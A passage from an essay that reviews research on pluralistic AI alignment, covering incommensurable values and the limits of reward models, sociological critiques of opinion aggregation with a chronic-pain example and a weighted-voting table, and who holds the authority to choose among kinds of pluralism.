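The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but she may still have no preference after the raise.

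This creates a problem for any method that relies on a single score:

1. Some options are neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as each other.
2. A reward model gives every option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
3. Therefore a reward model misrepresents such choices, however much data it learns from.

If the model gives staying and leaving equal rewards, and a higher salary adds anything to the reward for leaving, it must treat leaving with that salary as the better choice. Her decisions would not expose the mistake, because the same recorded choice can arise in different ways. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between cities they couldn't compare, or may have formed the preference while deliberating.

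Sorensen and colleagues concede that jury benchmarks, like trade-off steerable ones, assume that values are commensurable. Their multi-objective benchmarks do not need this assumption as long as the scores are kept separate.

A defender can reply that people have to make these choices anyway, and that a score can record a decision without measuring a deeper quantity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where most people readily trade quality against price. For harder choices, they suggest scoring each value separately and using an assistant that helps the user think without declaring one option the best.

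Current models may not reliably handle conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 prompts they had written to involve these difficulties. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

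*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends Berlin's argument to written principles, on the grounds that applying them to a case requires a common measure of values, which pluralists say does not exist. If so, negotiated standards have the same problem. But this goes too far, because a judge can put a fair trial ahead of press freedom in one case, and give reasons, without measuring the two on a common scale.

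The objection barely affects Overton pluralism, since a model can describe options without ranking them. It affects steerable pluralism when a user asks for a weighted mix of values, but not when the user names only one. Distributional pluralism needs no common scale because it counts people rather than amounts of value. However, a survey without a "can't compare" option will record arbitrary picks as opinions.

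Much of social choice theory is more vulnerable. Arrow's theorem assumes that each person can rank all the options, and the usual theoretical case for adding up utilities assumes even more. That case relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

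U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A person with incommensurable values does not have a complete set of preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Voting theorists can accept incomplete ballots, but then the results are often incomplete too.

### Power and institutions

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, another paper from the Seoul workshop, draw on sociology to argue that pluralistic alignment treats opinions as if they came from nowhere:

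1. People's views depend on their roles and institutions, and some people have more power than others to decide which views count as legitimate.
2. A list of views or a table of percentages leaves this out.
3. Therefore a model that relies on either can present the effects of unequal power as a neutral picture of what people think.

Ratto and colleagues apply a different theorist to each form. George Herbert Mead held that people internalise what others expect of those in various roles and act on it. Ratto and colleagues therefore want an Overton response to attach views to roles, such as clinician or patient advocate, and to include each role's duties and limits. Jürgen Habermas argued that people should coordinate by giving and challenging reasons, so they would make steering a structured debate and not just an instruction. Pierre Bourdieu studied how authority is distributed within fields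 such as medicine and law. Following him, they would weight opinions in a distribution by considerations such as expertise and equity, as well as by how common the opinions are.

Their main example is a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The earliest specialist appointment is in six weeks, and the patient can't afford more time off work. Three simulated roles, representing clinical care, the patient's interests and the clinic's limited capacity, each make a recommendation and respond to the others. The system then advises the patient to ask the clinic for a reassessment and suggests ways to limit time off work.

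This is sensible advice, but the debate alone doesn't produce it, because the system also needs a rule that gives clinical risk priority when there is evidence of possible harm. Ratto and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, so nobody knows whether it would give better advice than a capable model that simply considers the patient's circumstances.

Weighting by position has a similar gap. Take the 10% of the city's residents who have limited mobility, of whom 20% favour A (broad expansion), 55% B (exemptions) and 25% C (no change). These are the city's overall shares if each of these residents counts more than once:

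| Weight of each resident with limited mobility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 3 | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| 5 | 38% | 41% | 21% |

The most common answer changes from A to B at some weight between 3 and 5, and Bourdieu's theory does not determine which weight is right. The two grounds for weighting can also conflict, because recognised experts often already have the most authority in a field.

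The objection is strongest against distributional pluralism when people use a model's percentages to guide a decision. It is weaker against Overton pluralism, because a response can mention who holds each view and who would bear the costs. It applies to steerable pluralism mainly when a choice involves other people.

Many voting rules satisfy an axiom called anonymity, which means the result does not depend on who cast which ballot. Ratto and colleagues' argument counts against this axiom, but the axiom has a good defence, because equal votes give powerless people as much influence over the count as powerful ones. Equal votes do not correct inequality in who sets the options or whose opinions reach the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues treat those as separate questions that developers must answer before any vote.

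### Authority to choose a kind of pluralism

Ratto and colleagues describe the selection of roles as a governance decision. Kasirzadeh's framework for such decisions separates two levels. First-order choices determine what counts as a value, whose values to include, and how to measure and combine them. Second-order choices determine who has the legitimate authority to make the first-order choices, and by what process. In the car-free streets example, polling the residents and reproducing the share who hold each view is a first-order choice. Letting the city council rather than the AI company decide whom to poll is a second-order choice.

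"Value pluralism" can therefore describe quite different systems. One developer might score helpfulness and honesty separately, another might collect pairwise choices from a representative sample, and a third might write principles. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh suggests that psychological theories of basic human values could give these design choices a firmer foundation than asking people what they prefer. Even if these theories help define values, they can't establish who has the right to choose among definitions.

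Her criticism applies to all three forms and to axiomatic aggregation, since a voting rule can satisfy every axiom its designer wants even if nobody authorised the designer to use it. It applies equally to the alternatives, because someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder in a negotiation, what belongs in the floor and which roles take part in a debate.

One reply is that the demand for authority has no natural end, because someone must also decide who may make the second-order choices. Existing institutions usually settle this for local questions. For example, residents who dislike their council's choice of survey can vote the council out. But no elected body represents all the users of a global chatbot.
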